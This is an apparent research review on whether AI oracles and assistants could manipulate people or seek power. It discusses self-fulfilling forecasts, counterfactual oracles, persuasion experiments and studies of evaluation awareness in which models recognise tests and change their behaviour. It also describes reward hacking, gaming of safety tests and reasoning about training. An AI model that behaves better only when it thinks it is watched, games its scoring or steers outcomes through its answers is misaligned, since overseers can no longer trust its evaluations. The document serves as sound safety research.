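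The toy setting is useful evidence about where the threshold is, because the network learned to steer a decision without anything like human-level intelligence. It learned to do so because its training rewarded steering. But Hudson added that reward deliberately, so we can't tell from the experiment how often ordinary training would have the same result.

### Would a language model do it?

Language models begin by learning to predict text that already exists. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that this gives them no incentive either to account for their own influence or to ignore it. The training data contains no case in which the model's own prediction changed the outcome, or should have changed it but didn't. How the model behaves once its predictions affect outcomes therefore depends on how it generalises. The data does include people reasoning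 about how forecasts will affect events, so a model could learn that kind of reasoning and apply it to its own predictions.

Hubinger and colleagues think the dangerous case is a model that chooses its prediction to manipulate the outcome. Even a model with no long-range goal, optimised only for the accuracy of its current answer, would do best by making the future stable and predictable, and they point out that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. They think it is plausible that language models will maximise accuracy in this way, and that it would be dangerous, but they don't claim that models generally will.

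If people refuse to act on a forecast of something terrible, that gives some protection, but it also favours futures that merely look good to the reader. And people sometimes bring about an outcome they all dislike. If an oracle predicts a market crash, each investor is better off selling, even though everyone would prefer that nobody sold.

Training may favour a model that reports its honest estimate over one that works out which report will score best. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes argue that the honest policy is simpler. Both models have to estimate the probabilities, but the second has to do a further calculation, which does not improve its score during training on past data. I find this fairly persuasive for a model that has only learned to predict text, and less so for an assistant that developers have then trained with rewards for its answers. Even the honest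 model needs some way to choose between forecasts when several would come true if reported.

A limited search of research preprints found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tests whether a language model chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts according to their expected score. The evidence consists of mathematics, toy networks and arguments about generalisation. The bank illustration requires only school arithmetic, so a lack of mathematical ability is unlikely to protect us. Whether assistants represent the effects of their answers at all is a separate question.

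### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the counterfactual oracle as a remedy. It earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Usually, the oracle answers, receives a reward of zero and shuts down before people see the answer. Occasionally, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system scores it once the facts are known.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where S scores the answer o against F, the quantity to forecast, and I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The best answer is E(F | erasure), the expected value of F when nobody reads the forecast, which is 6 for the company.

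*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains the design as removing arrows from a causal diagram. When people read the answer, nothing the oracle does can affect its reward. The reward depends on the answer only when nobody reads it, and then the answer can't affect the world. The oracle therefore never has both an incentive and an opportunity to influence the world through its answer. If the automatic scoring is secure, this should hold for an oracle of any ability.

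Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, whose profits without a forecast ranged from 0 to 25. The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. The remaining error follows from their formula, in which a published forecast is too low by 30% of the profit the company would have made without it, or 1.8 for the company that would have made 6 and 7.5 for the most profitable one. The experiment shows that the training method produces the intended forecasts, but it is a weak test of safety because such a simple network could not have planned an escape or manipulated investors anyway.

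Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, since anyone reading it knows it wasn't hidden. Such an answer can also do damage. Suppose the invented bank would have a 0.6 chance of failing if nobody published a forecast. The counterfactual oracle reports 0.6, the depositors panic, and the chance rises to 0.95. The answer caused the run even though the oracle had no incentive to cause one.

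The design also limits which questions people can ask. If they want to know whether a medical treatment works, someone must try the treatment after an erasure, or there will be nothing to score. People must also not respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question. Rubi and Johannes think operators who badly want an answer would probably ask again, perhaps in different words. The hidden answer would then be scored against a world that a related answer had influenced.

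They add that two counterfactual oracles could undo each other's safeguards. Suppose two firms each own an oracle that ignores the effect of its own forecast but accounts for the effect of the other's. Under the company formula, if one forecasts 6, the other should forecast 7.8, and the first should then forecast 8.88. The two agree only at 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to avoid.

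Applying the idea to a language model by telling it that nobody will read its prediction is even harder. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model would infer that something strange had happened, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI. Using a random number to decide whether anyone reads the prediction would make the scenario less strange, but other AI systems might still anticipate the prediction and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the model would probably have to predict a world without powerful AI.

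Recent proposals try to address the choice between forecasts more directly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) keeps the counterfactual question but has a second copy of the system check whether revealing the answer might cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lets the system forecast the effects of its own answers, but never uses the consequences of those answers to decide how to train it. If several forecasts would each come true if reported, separate code chooses between them using explicit rules that people can audit. Someone still has to write those rules, and the safety argument depends on the assumption that training doesn't favour dangerous predictors by accident.

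Heitzig would rather remove the oracle's choice of answer. His oracle uses a fixed rule to calculate a range that will contain the outcome however people interpret that range. For the company, the rule gives a forecast of 6 to 10.5. The oracle then can't pick a convenient number, but investors learn less than they would from a single figure.

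## Do AI assistants model the effect of their answers on people?

An oracle can choose an answer for its effect only if it represents that effect in some way. The bank oracle needed just two numbers to do this. This is harder for an assistant that advises people, because what they do with its advice depends on who they are, what they know and what they want.

### Four abilities

"Modelling one's influence" can mean at least four things. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether to put his savings into his brother-in-law's restaurant.

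- The assistant could represent who he is: probably in his fifties, not rich, and keen to keep the peace at home.
- It could predict how people react to a message, for instance that a story about one bankrupt chef puts them off more than a table of failure rates.
- It could plan what to say to change this particular man's mind. By asking him questions, it might learn that he already knows the failure rates and is mainly afraid of upsetting his wife, and then suggest a tactful way to refuse.
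- It could represent its own answer as the cause, so that it expects him to do different things depending on what it says now.

Someone can have one of these abilities without another. A pollster can predict how the public will react to a slogan without persuading anyone, and a child can plan how to get sweets from one grandparent while knowing little about people in general. The influence model in the threshold claim combines predicting a reaction with representing one's own answer as the cause of that reaction. Planning how to influence a particular person is called planning theory of mind.

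### What models represent about their users

Researchers use probes to look for representations of the user inside a network. These are simple classifiers that predict a fact, such as the user's age group, from the numbers inside the network as it processes a conversation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes for age, gender, education and social class in Llama 2 Chat, an open model with 13 billion weights. The researchers trained them on thousands of synthetic conversations, including 4,000 for age. Chen, Wu and colleagues report similar evidence of an internal "User Model" in several open chatbots in *What Kind of User Are You?*.

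A probe's success may not show that the model represents its user, because the probe may only be picking up words in the text. If a user mentions her homework, for example, that word alone suggests she is probably young. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, which is how well simple features of the text predict the same fact, and a ceiling, which is how well the whole text could predict it. Suppose word counts identify the age group 85% of the time, the best possible method manages 95%, and the probe manages 86%. The probe has then covered only a tenth of the distance between floor and ceiling. Garg found that simple word features predicted age, gender, education and class about as well as the published probes did. The probes' accuracy therefore can't establish that the model represents its user, though it doesn't rule that out.

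Other evidence is harder to explain by word counting. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on prompts in which users stated their demographics. The same probes then worked when the only clues were indirect, such as a name or an occupation. A word counter trained on the sentence "I am a woman" would not connect the name Emily with women. The models included Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, both from 2025. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, edited models' internal states. Their decoder, which extracts a model's representation of its user, predicted how the model's behaviour would change after such edits. This suggests that the representation affects the answers. The decoder also did better than asking the model directly about the user.

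Modeling a user is different from modeling how an answer will affect them, but it can be enough to cause harm. In an example from Choi and colleagues, an assistant infers that someone is paranoid and then reinforces that person's unfounded fears, which it can do without foreseeing the result.

### Predicting how people will react

There is much more evidence that models can predict reactions. For a 2026 *Nature* study, the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 American participants. In a simple experiment of this kind, one group reads a message and another doesn't, and the difference between their answers is the message's effect. The researchers gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a description of an imaginary respondent, the message and the survey question, and asked how that person would respond. They then compared the simulated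 answers across groups to get a predicted effect.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper on the project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the actual effects, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Its predictions also remained accurate for experiments that were unpublished when its training data ended, so it can't simply have memorised the results.

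GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of an effect. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, notes that its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation doesn't reflect this error, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. The error may also not matter to someone choosing the most effective message, who only needs the predictions to be in the right order. The *Nature* study tested a harmful version of this task by asking GPT-4 to identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. As Bickley notes, a model that refuses to write such content might still help someone choose the most damaging post from a list.

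The ability extends beyond surveys, and developers can improve it through training. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes a method that predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments on real-world behaviour with 78% accuracy, though it was less accurate on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025), two small models trained on data from past experiments matched the spread of human answers 12% to 13% better than OpenAI's GPT-4o.

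Predictions about subgroups and individuals are weaker. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, finds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. Researchers have also built "digital twins", models instructed to answer as a particular person would. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which the twins failed to replicate the views of the people they copied. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) identifies five systematic distortions in such twins.

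An assistant that knows only how the average person reacts would therefore be a poor judge of the man with the restaurant. But that knowledge could still be powerful if the assistant had a very large audience, because a message that works slightly better on average changes many minds even if it fails with most people.

Since 2023, people have been able to build a rough equivalent of the bank oracle's influence model for persuasive messages by asking GPT-4 to predict how readers would respond to each one. Researchers requested the predictions in these studies, which didn't examine whether an assistant makes such predictions about its own replies without being asked.

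### The three-proposal game

Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of what someone believes and wants. Most tests of it have the model reason about people it isn't interacting with. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and the model must predict where Sally will look for it. A model can pass by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

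In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made the model a participant instead. A persuader talks to a target, who must choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust for a policy on AI. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five.

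The researchers designed the game so that a persuader who tells the target everything loses. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target initially prefers C. Two of the four facts the target lacks, perhaps that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, would move the target to A. If the target learns all four, it will choose B. The persuader has to reveal those two facts and withhold the others, and which facts to reveal depends on what the target already knows and values.

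The persuader sees what the target knows and wants in the revealed condition, but has to find out by asking in the hidden condition. Moore and colleagues treat better-than-chance performance in the hidden condition as the mark of planning theory of mind, because the persuader must work out what it doesn't know about the target, ask about it, and then choose what to say.

The target in the first experiment was a "naively rational" bot. It believed every fact it heard, always chose the best proposal given its values and information, and answered questions honestly, but never volunteered anything. Flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won 65% of its games in the revealed condition but only 6% in the hidden one. Human persuaders won 22% and 29%, respectively. Chance was between 7.5% and 10%.

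The transcripts suggest that o3 failed because it revealed too many facts and asked too few questions. In the hidden condition, it revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game, when the winning move was to reveal two. The human persuaders revealed 2.5 and asked 6.1 questions per game, compared with o3's 4.7.

The human results came from an earlier version of the study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which compared people with OpenAI's o1-preview. People did better by 11 percentage points in the hidden condition, but in the revealed condition o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22% of theirs. The gap in the hidden condition was larger for the newer o3, at 23 points. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama models also struggled. Some people never persuaded the bot in five attempts, while others succeeded every time.

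### People are easier to persuade than the bot

Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with people. In the second experiment, with 152 participants, the targets played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal under those values. In the third, with 79 participants, the targets followed their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the persuader won, with the number of games in brackets.

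| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% (about 200) | 29% (202) |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% (about 200) | 22% (199) |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% (43) | 34% (44) |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% (35) | 35% (62) |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% (23) | 37% (57) |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% (18) | 54% (48) |

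With human targets, o3 did better than human persuaders in all four comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant only in the two revealed conditions. The samples are small (the 94% is 17 wins out of 18), and the researchers had to discard more than half the games, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the values the game assumed. The firmest result is that o3 persuaded people far more often than chance in the hidden conditions, where it had failed with the bot.

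It did so without asking them more about what they knew or wanted. When the human targets had assigned values, o3 asked about these things only 0.4 times per hidden game. Moore and colleagues also calculated that the bot, given the same information, would have picked o3's proposal in 2% of those games, while the people picked it in 51%.

In the second experiment, people almost never chose worse for themselves than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot stuck with its first preference, whereas a person might go along with the persuader. People also volunteered what they wanted, so o3 didn't have to ask. In the third experiment, o3 could also try to change people's values. For example, it told one target that tight safety controls often hide problems.

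### Associative and causal theory of mind

Moore and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two kinds of theory of mind. Associative theory of mind links observable cues to behaviour, such as "people who say they care about safety tend to choose the safe option". Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as the hidden causes of behaviour, so someone who has it can work out which of a person's beliefs to change and what that person will then do. Planning theory of mind is the use of this causal understanding to decide what to say or do.

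On this account, o3 works by association. When it is given the target's preferences, it only has to match them with the facts. When it isn't, it has no model of the target that would show what information is missing, so nothing prompts it to ask the right question. Instead, it produces many relevant arguments, which work on people but not on the bot.

The explanation fits the data, but so do others. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 might have struggled to plan over many steps or keep track of what it had learned, or that an unusually unhelpful conversation partner might have hurt its performance. They also divide the task into finding out what the target thinks and calculating which facts will change its choice. In the revealed condition, o3 was much better than people at the calculation, so its weakness may have been fairly narrow, and a system that learned to ask more questions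 might overcome much of it.

### Creating beliefs through action

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to make simulated characters believe things without talking to them, by moving people and objects between rooms. One goal was for Olivia to believe the laptop was in the break room when it was in reception. The solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Harder tasks involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, or several goals at once.

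Of the 600 tasks, 440 involved a false belief, and the figures below are for those. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal had already been achieved and asked the models who believed what. They could then compare how well the models understood beliefs with how well they created them.

| | Answered every question correctly | Created the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
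| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions about beliefs but could create them only about a third of the time. GPT-5 was slightly worse at the questions but more than twice as good at creating beliefs. A good score on a test that only asks questions about beliefs is therefore poor evidence of planning ability.

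The 40 human participants succeeded on roughly 55% of the false-belief tasks, and only GPT-5 did better. They had all passed two practice tasks, and they used a click-and-drag display because people had done unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot. Their performance also varied less than the stronger models' when the setting of the same problem changed, for example from a hotel to a wedding reception.

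Every model, like the human group, was better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Letting Olivia see the laptop is enough to give her a true belief, but giving her a false one also requires controlling what she doesn't see. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high on false-belief tasks as on true-belief ones. Slater and colleagues call this "a positive signal for alignment efforts", since deception was harder than honest communication. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested, so it may shrink as models become more capable.

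GPT-5's success is consistent with o3's failure in the hidden condition. Slater's characters go where they are sent and believe exactly what they see, and nothing they have seen is hidden from the model, so it never has to discover what someone secretly knows or wants. In that respect, the task is closer to Moore and colleagues' revealed condition, where o3 also did well. GPT-5 can evidently plan a sequence of actions to produce a belief, but it might still fail to ask Moore and colleagues' bot the right questions.

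### The answer as a cause

There is less evidence on whether an assistant represents its answer as the cause of what someone does next. According to Moore and colleagues, a persuader with a causal model can ask, "if I say X, what impact will that have on my target?" GPT-5 must have had something like this causal model when it moved Olivia before the laptop, because the order matters only for its effect on her. In the revealed condition, o3 may have had a simpler version, although matching facts to preferences could also explain its success.

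In both experiments, though, the researchers told the model to change what the target believed or chose. The man asking about the restaurant gives no such instruction. An assistant could write him a balanced answer without modeling what he will do with it, or it could predict his decision and adjust the answer accordingly. The two replies might look the same, and we can't tell from Moore's and Slater's experiments which happens in ordinary use.

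A model could learn about its effects on people from conversations. Unlike the text that a model first learns to predict, a chat includes the user's responses to the assistant's own answers. Training on whole conversations could therefore teach a model how its answers and users' responses are related.

### What the results mean for the threshold claim

The threshold claim's second premise is that current assistants lack a necessary ability. The results from the hidden condition support this for the models Moore and colleagues tested, at least for planning theory of mind. But o1-preview came out in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025. By December 2026, even o3 was almost 20 months old, and developers had released several generations of stronger models. The newest model Slater and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. A search of research preprints found no later model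 that had played the three-proposal game, and nobody seems to have published evidence on whether the assistants people use now would still fail it.

The evidence gives less support to the first premise, that manipulation requires planning theory of mind. A model that showed no sign of this ability persuaded people about as well as other people did, or better. Large trials against expert human persuaders can measure how persuasive models are, but they reveal little about the abilities involved, because a model can win an open debate with stock arguments and plenty of facts.

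The targets in the second experiment rarely ended up worse off, so a defender of the threshold claim could fairly reply that it showed persuasion, not manipulation. But what worked on people there would also work for bad advice, because volume, fluency, a familiar argument and a listener's willingness to cooperate don't depend on the conclusion being true.

The defender could also say that planning becomes necessary when the listener is careful. Moore and colleagues suspect something similar, based on a psychological theory that people either examine an argument closely or react to superficial cues. They predict that human persuaders may do better than models like o3 with listeners who think hard, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, planning theory of mind matters most against someone like the suspicious keeper in the early writings on oracles, who reveals nothing. The bot is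 silent like that keeper, though a real keeper would also wonder why the oracle had mentioned only two facts. Most people who use an assistant are more like the human targets, because they explain their problem, say what they want and hope for help.

The evidence for one of the two premises is also more likely to be out of date. Stronger models may already succeed with the bot where o3 failed, but they probably haven't lost its ability to persuade people without planning. Repeating the bot test on these models would be easy, since Moore and colleagues have published their code and the test needs no human participants.

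## Do AI assistants know what they are and how they are situated?

A system can persuade someone without knowing anything about itself. Seeking resources seems different, and according to the threshold claim it requires strategic self-awareness. The reasoning is the same as for Yudkowsky's off-switch. If a system doesn't know that people score its answers, retrain it and may replace it, it has no reason to shape its answers around those facts. It also can't seek better hardware for itself if it doesn't know that it runs on hardware.

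### Two accounts of the ability

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith worried about systems that have advanced capability, can make and carry out plans, and have "strategic awareness." A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, reasonably accurately, what would happen if it gained and kept power over people and the world. Any good language model can write an essay on why some coups succeed, but it meets Carlsmith's definition only if it uses that knowledge to make its own plans.

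In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) describe a closely related skill they call situational awareness. The better a system can identify which of its general knowledge applies to itself and its circumstances, and act on that knowledge, the more situational awareness it has. A system with a lot of it would know what behaviour its supervisors are looking for, what hardware it runs on and how people might use copies of it.

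Their main concern is reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring. In one experiment, human raters were supposed to reward a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. It didn't need to know about the raters, because training strengthened whatever they approved of. A system that does know about its raters could behave as intended most of the time and exploit a flaw only where it predicts that nobody will notice. If people punish the misbehaviour they catch, the system might learn which kinds go unnoticed.

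But selection can make a system behave differently under test even if it lacks strategic self-awareness. Ngo and colleagues mention simulated organisms that evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards, which they call a precursor of the problem. These organisms presumably had no idea what they were.

Researchers have tested the parts of this ability separately: whether an AI assistant can state facts about itself, predict its own behaviour, recognise a test, and use any of this in a decision.

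### Facts about itself

Assistants have been able to state facts about themselves for years. Ngo and colleagues asked a March 2023 version of GPT-4 difficult questions about its architecture and training, and it answered 85% correctly. Earlier models' results on such questions were inconclusive.

A model can learn these facts by reading about them, as it learns geography. Developers train new assistants on text that describes older ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives June 2026 as the end of the model's training data. By then, people had published a great deal about how developers train and test assistants. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests that developers filter out text about specific training environments, tests and methods of oversight. Cam acknowledges that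 the proposal rests mainly on intuition and conceptual argument.

### Predicting its own behaviour

Knowing that one is a language model is different from knowing what one will do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured the behaviour of nine models in nine evaluations, covering bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools, among other things. Three of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were frontier models, among the most capable available.

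In one evaluation, a model answers an exam question correctly, the user objects, and the researchers record whether the model abandons its answer. They measure how often it does so in each of many school and university subjects, then ask the model to predict those rates. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject.

For a useful comparison, Blandfort and Pawar also tested predictions that weren't about the model itself. They asked about "capable AI agents in general", and they checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted this model's behavior. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

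| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Asked about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Asked about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
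| Average behaviour of the other models, with no question asked | 0.53 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is too small to mean much, but it gives no sign that a model has special access to its own tendencies. Showing a model its own record on other parts of an evaluation helped, but another model given the same record did better.

This result would be trivial if all models behaved alike, because there would be no individual differences to know about. Models are nearly alike in which exam subjects they find hard, with only about 4% of the measurable variation specific to a model. But in one evaluation of rule-following with tools, about 97% of it was model-specific. Even that evidence is imperfect, because the models saw only the start of each task and had to forecast a long interaction.

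Blandfort and Pawar did not detect any advantage for frontier models over smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for models' descriptions of themselves was 0.02 higher for frontier models (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. An assistant's assurance that it would never manipulate anyone is therefore weak evidence. In Anthropic's interviews, Claude Mythos 5.1's most frequent concern was likewise that its reports about itself might be invalid, and its answers often included the caveat that they might be positive only because of its training.

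### Evidence for introspection

Some earlier studies found more self-knowledge than this. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses, such as the second character of an answer they would give. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggested that models have some privileged access to themselves. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two options, without naming it. The models trained on risky choices then described themselves as inclined to take risks.

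Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested introspection more directly in 2025. Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was running, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models on this test, detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. More capable models generally did better.

These findings can all be correct, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model has some representation of its answer to a prompt while it processes that prompt, and training can teach it to report that representation. But how often the model gives in to objections about chemistry is a fact about thousands of conversations, and perhaps nothing inside the model represents it at any one moment. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour,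 the models got better at narrow self-predictions, but the training also changed their behaviour, so each model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

The distinction matters for strategic shaping. To spread a plan across a vast number of separate conversations without communicating between them, an assistant would have to predict what it was saying in the others. The weak correlations suggest it would do this badly. But a plan might depend on predicting a few particular answers, which is closer to what Binder and colleagues tested, and models seem better at that.

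### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it by showing 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asking which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

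The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the company's older ones. OpenAI's three models scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83 in order of release. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

A high score doesn't mean that a model can be confident it is in a test. In another part of the study, models asked similar questions about real coding sessions answered "test" roughly half the time. Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms in ordinary use, because real conversations far outnumber tests. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and a model flags 90% of tests and 20% of real conversations. Only about one flagged conversation in 220 would be a test. If the model behaved well whenever it suspected a test, it would also behave well in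 a fifth of its real conversations.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured the models' ability, not how often they raise the subject unasked, which varies enormously. They report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in one set of tests for scheming, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic declined in October 2025 to give full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports no such remark in at least 93.9% of outputs from each of six open models on a test of honesty. The scenarios probably explain part of the difference, since a bizarre story about blackmail is easier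 to recognise as artificial than a plain question is.

A model that doesn't mention being tested may also still have noticed. Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, and the model didn't always put that awareness into words. According to the online summary *Evaluation Awareness*, the company's analysis of internal activity in the earlier Mythos Preview suggested that in about 29% of transcripts the model privately considered it likely that it was being tested.

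### Does recognition rise smoothly with scale?

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) describes probes of 15 open models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. The internal signal that separates tests from real use grew with model size along a power law, meaning that each doubling in size multiplied the signal by about the same factor. If that held generally, developers could forecast a larger model's evaluation awareness before building it.

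*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) disputes the earlier finding that evaluation awareness rises with model size. The earlier work typically tested only one or two sizes per model family, so differences between families could have looked like an effect of size. The researchers tested more sizes per family and found no simple rise that held across families. In two families, the best place for a probe to detect evaluation awareness moved from late in the network to early as the models grew.

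What the models detect may also change with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models mostly reacted to a prompt's format, while larger ones often reasoned about its content. Their largest models had about 14 billion weights, so the finding applies to fairly small systems. Still, it suggests that a single score can combine sensitivity to format with reasoning about content, and only the latter resembles understanding one's situation.

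The trend across releases is clearer than the trend with model size. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026). The finding came from a group called Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, December 2026, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*).

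### Using the knowledge in a decision

For the threshold claim, whether a model acts on noticing a test matters more than whether it notices. Anthropic has tried to measure this by having an investigator examine a model's internal activity during an audit and then having a second model judge whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It apparently did in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gave little idea of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or by how much. A model that suspects a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing real seems to be at stake.

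*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026. It gave Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, since it came from a couple of days' work on one task. The line might have worked by hinting that someone would disapprove of shortcuts, though the same hint had little effect on Fable 5.1.

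There is also causal evidence that the internal signals associated with tests influence models' decisions. In several studies cited by Li and colleagues, behaviour relevant to safety changed when researchers strengthened or suppressed these signals.

None of this requires a model to understand why tests matter to it. It could have learned to behave carefully when text looks like a test, much as o3 seemed to persuade people by association, without modelling their beliefs. Reasoning about the consequences of training is harder to explain this way. According to a report Cam cites from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 spontaneously considered how its actions might affect its later behaviour through training. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 describes the model reasoning in detail about how a particular training algorithm strengthens some behaviours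 over others. A model that reasons like this has most of what strategic self-awareness requires, at least in those cases.

These results also make it harder to show that a model *lacks* an ability or a tendency. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom expected temptation tests to be informative only early in an AI's development, and that period may already be ending. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

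### Must a capable oracle model itself?

Apart from the evidence about existing assistants, some people argue on general grounds that no oracle could become highly capable without a model of itself. They reason that an oracle must learn new things to answer difficult questions, and that learning means changing itself. To do that well, it needs to know what it knows, what it doesn't know and how to learn it. An oracle that can think "I lack the data to answer this" seems very close to one that can think "I could answer this faster with more computing power". It isn't obvious how anyone would train an oracle to have the first thought without the second.

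The reply is that knowing the limits of one's knowledge is different from wanting to remove them. A doctor can tell a patient that only a scan could settle the diagnosis without planning to acquire a scanner. Training can also reward the two separately. A proper scoring rule rewards an oracle for reporting its uncertainty accurately, but rewards acquiring hardware only if the oracle has some way of getting it and is scored on what happens afterwards.

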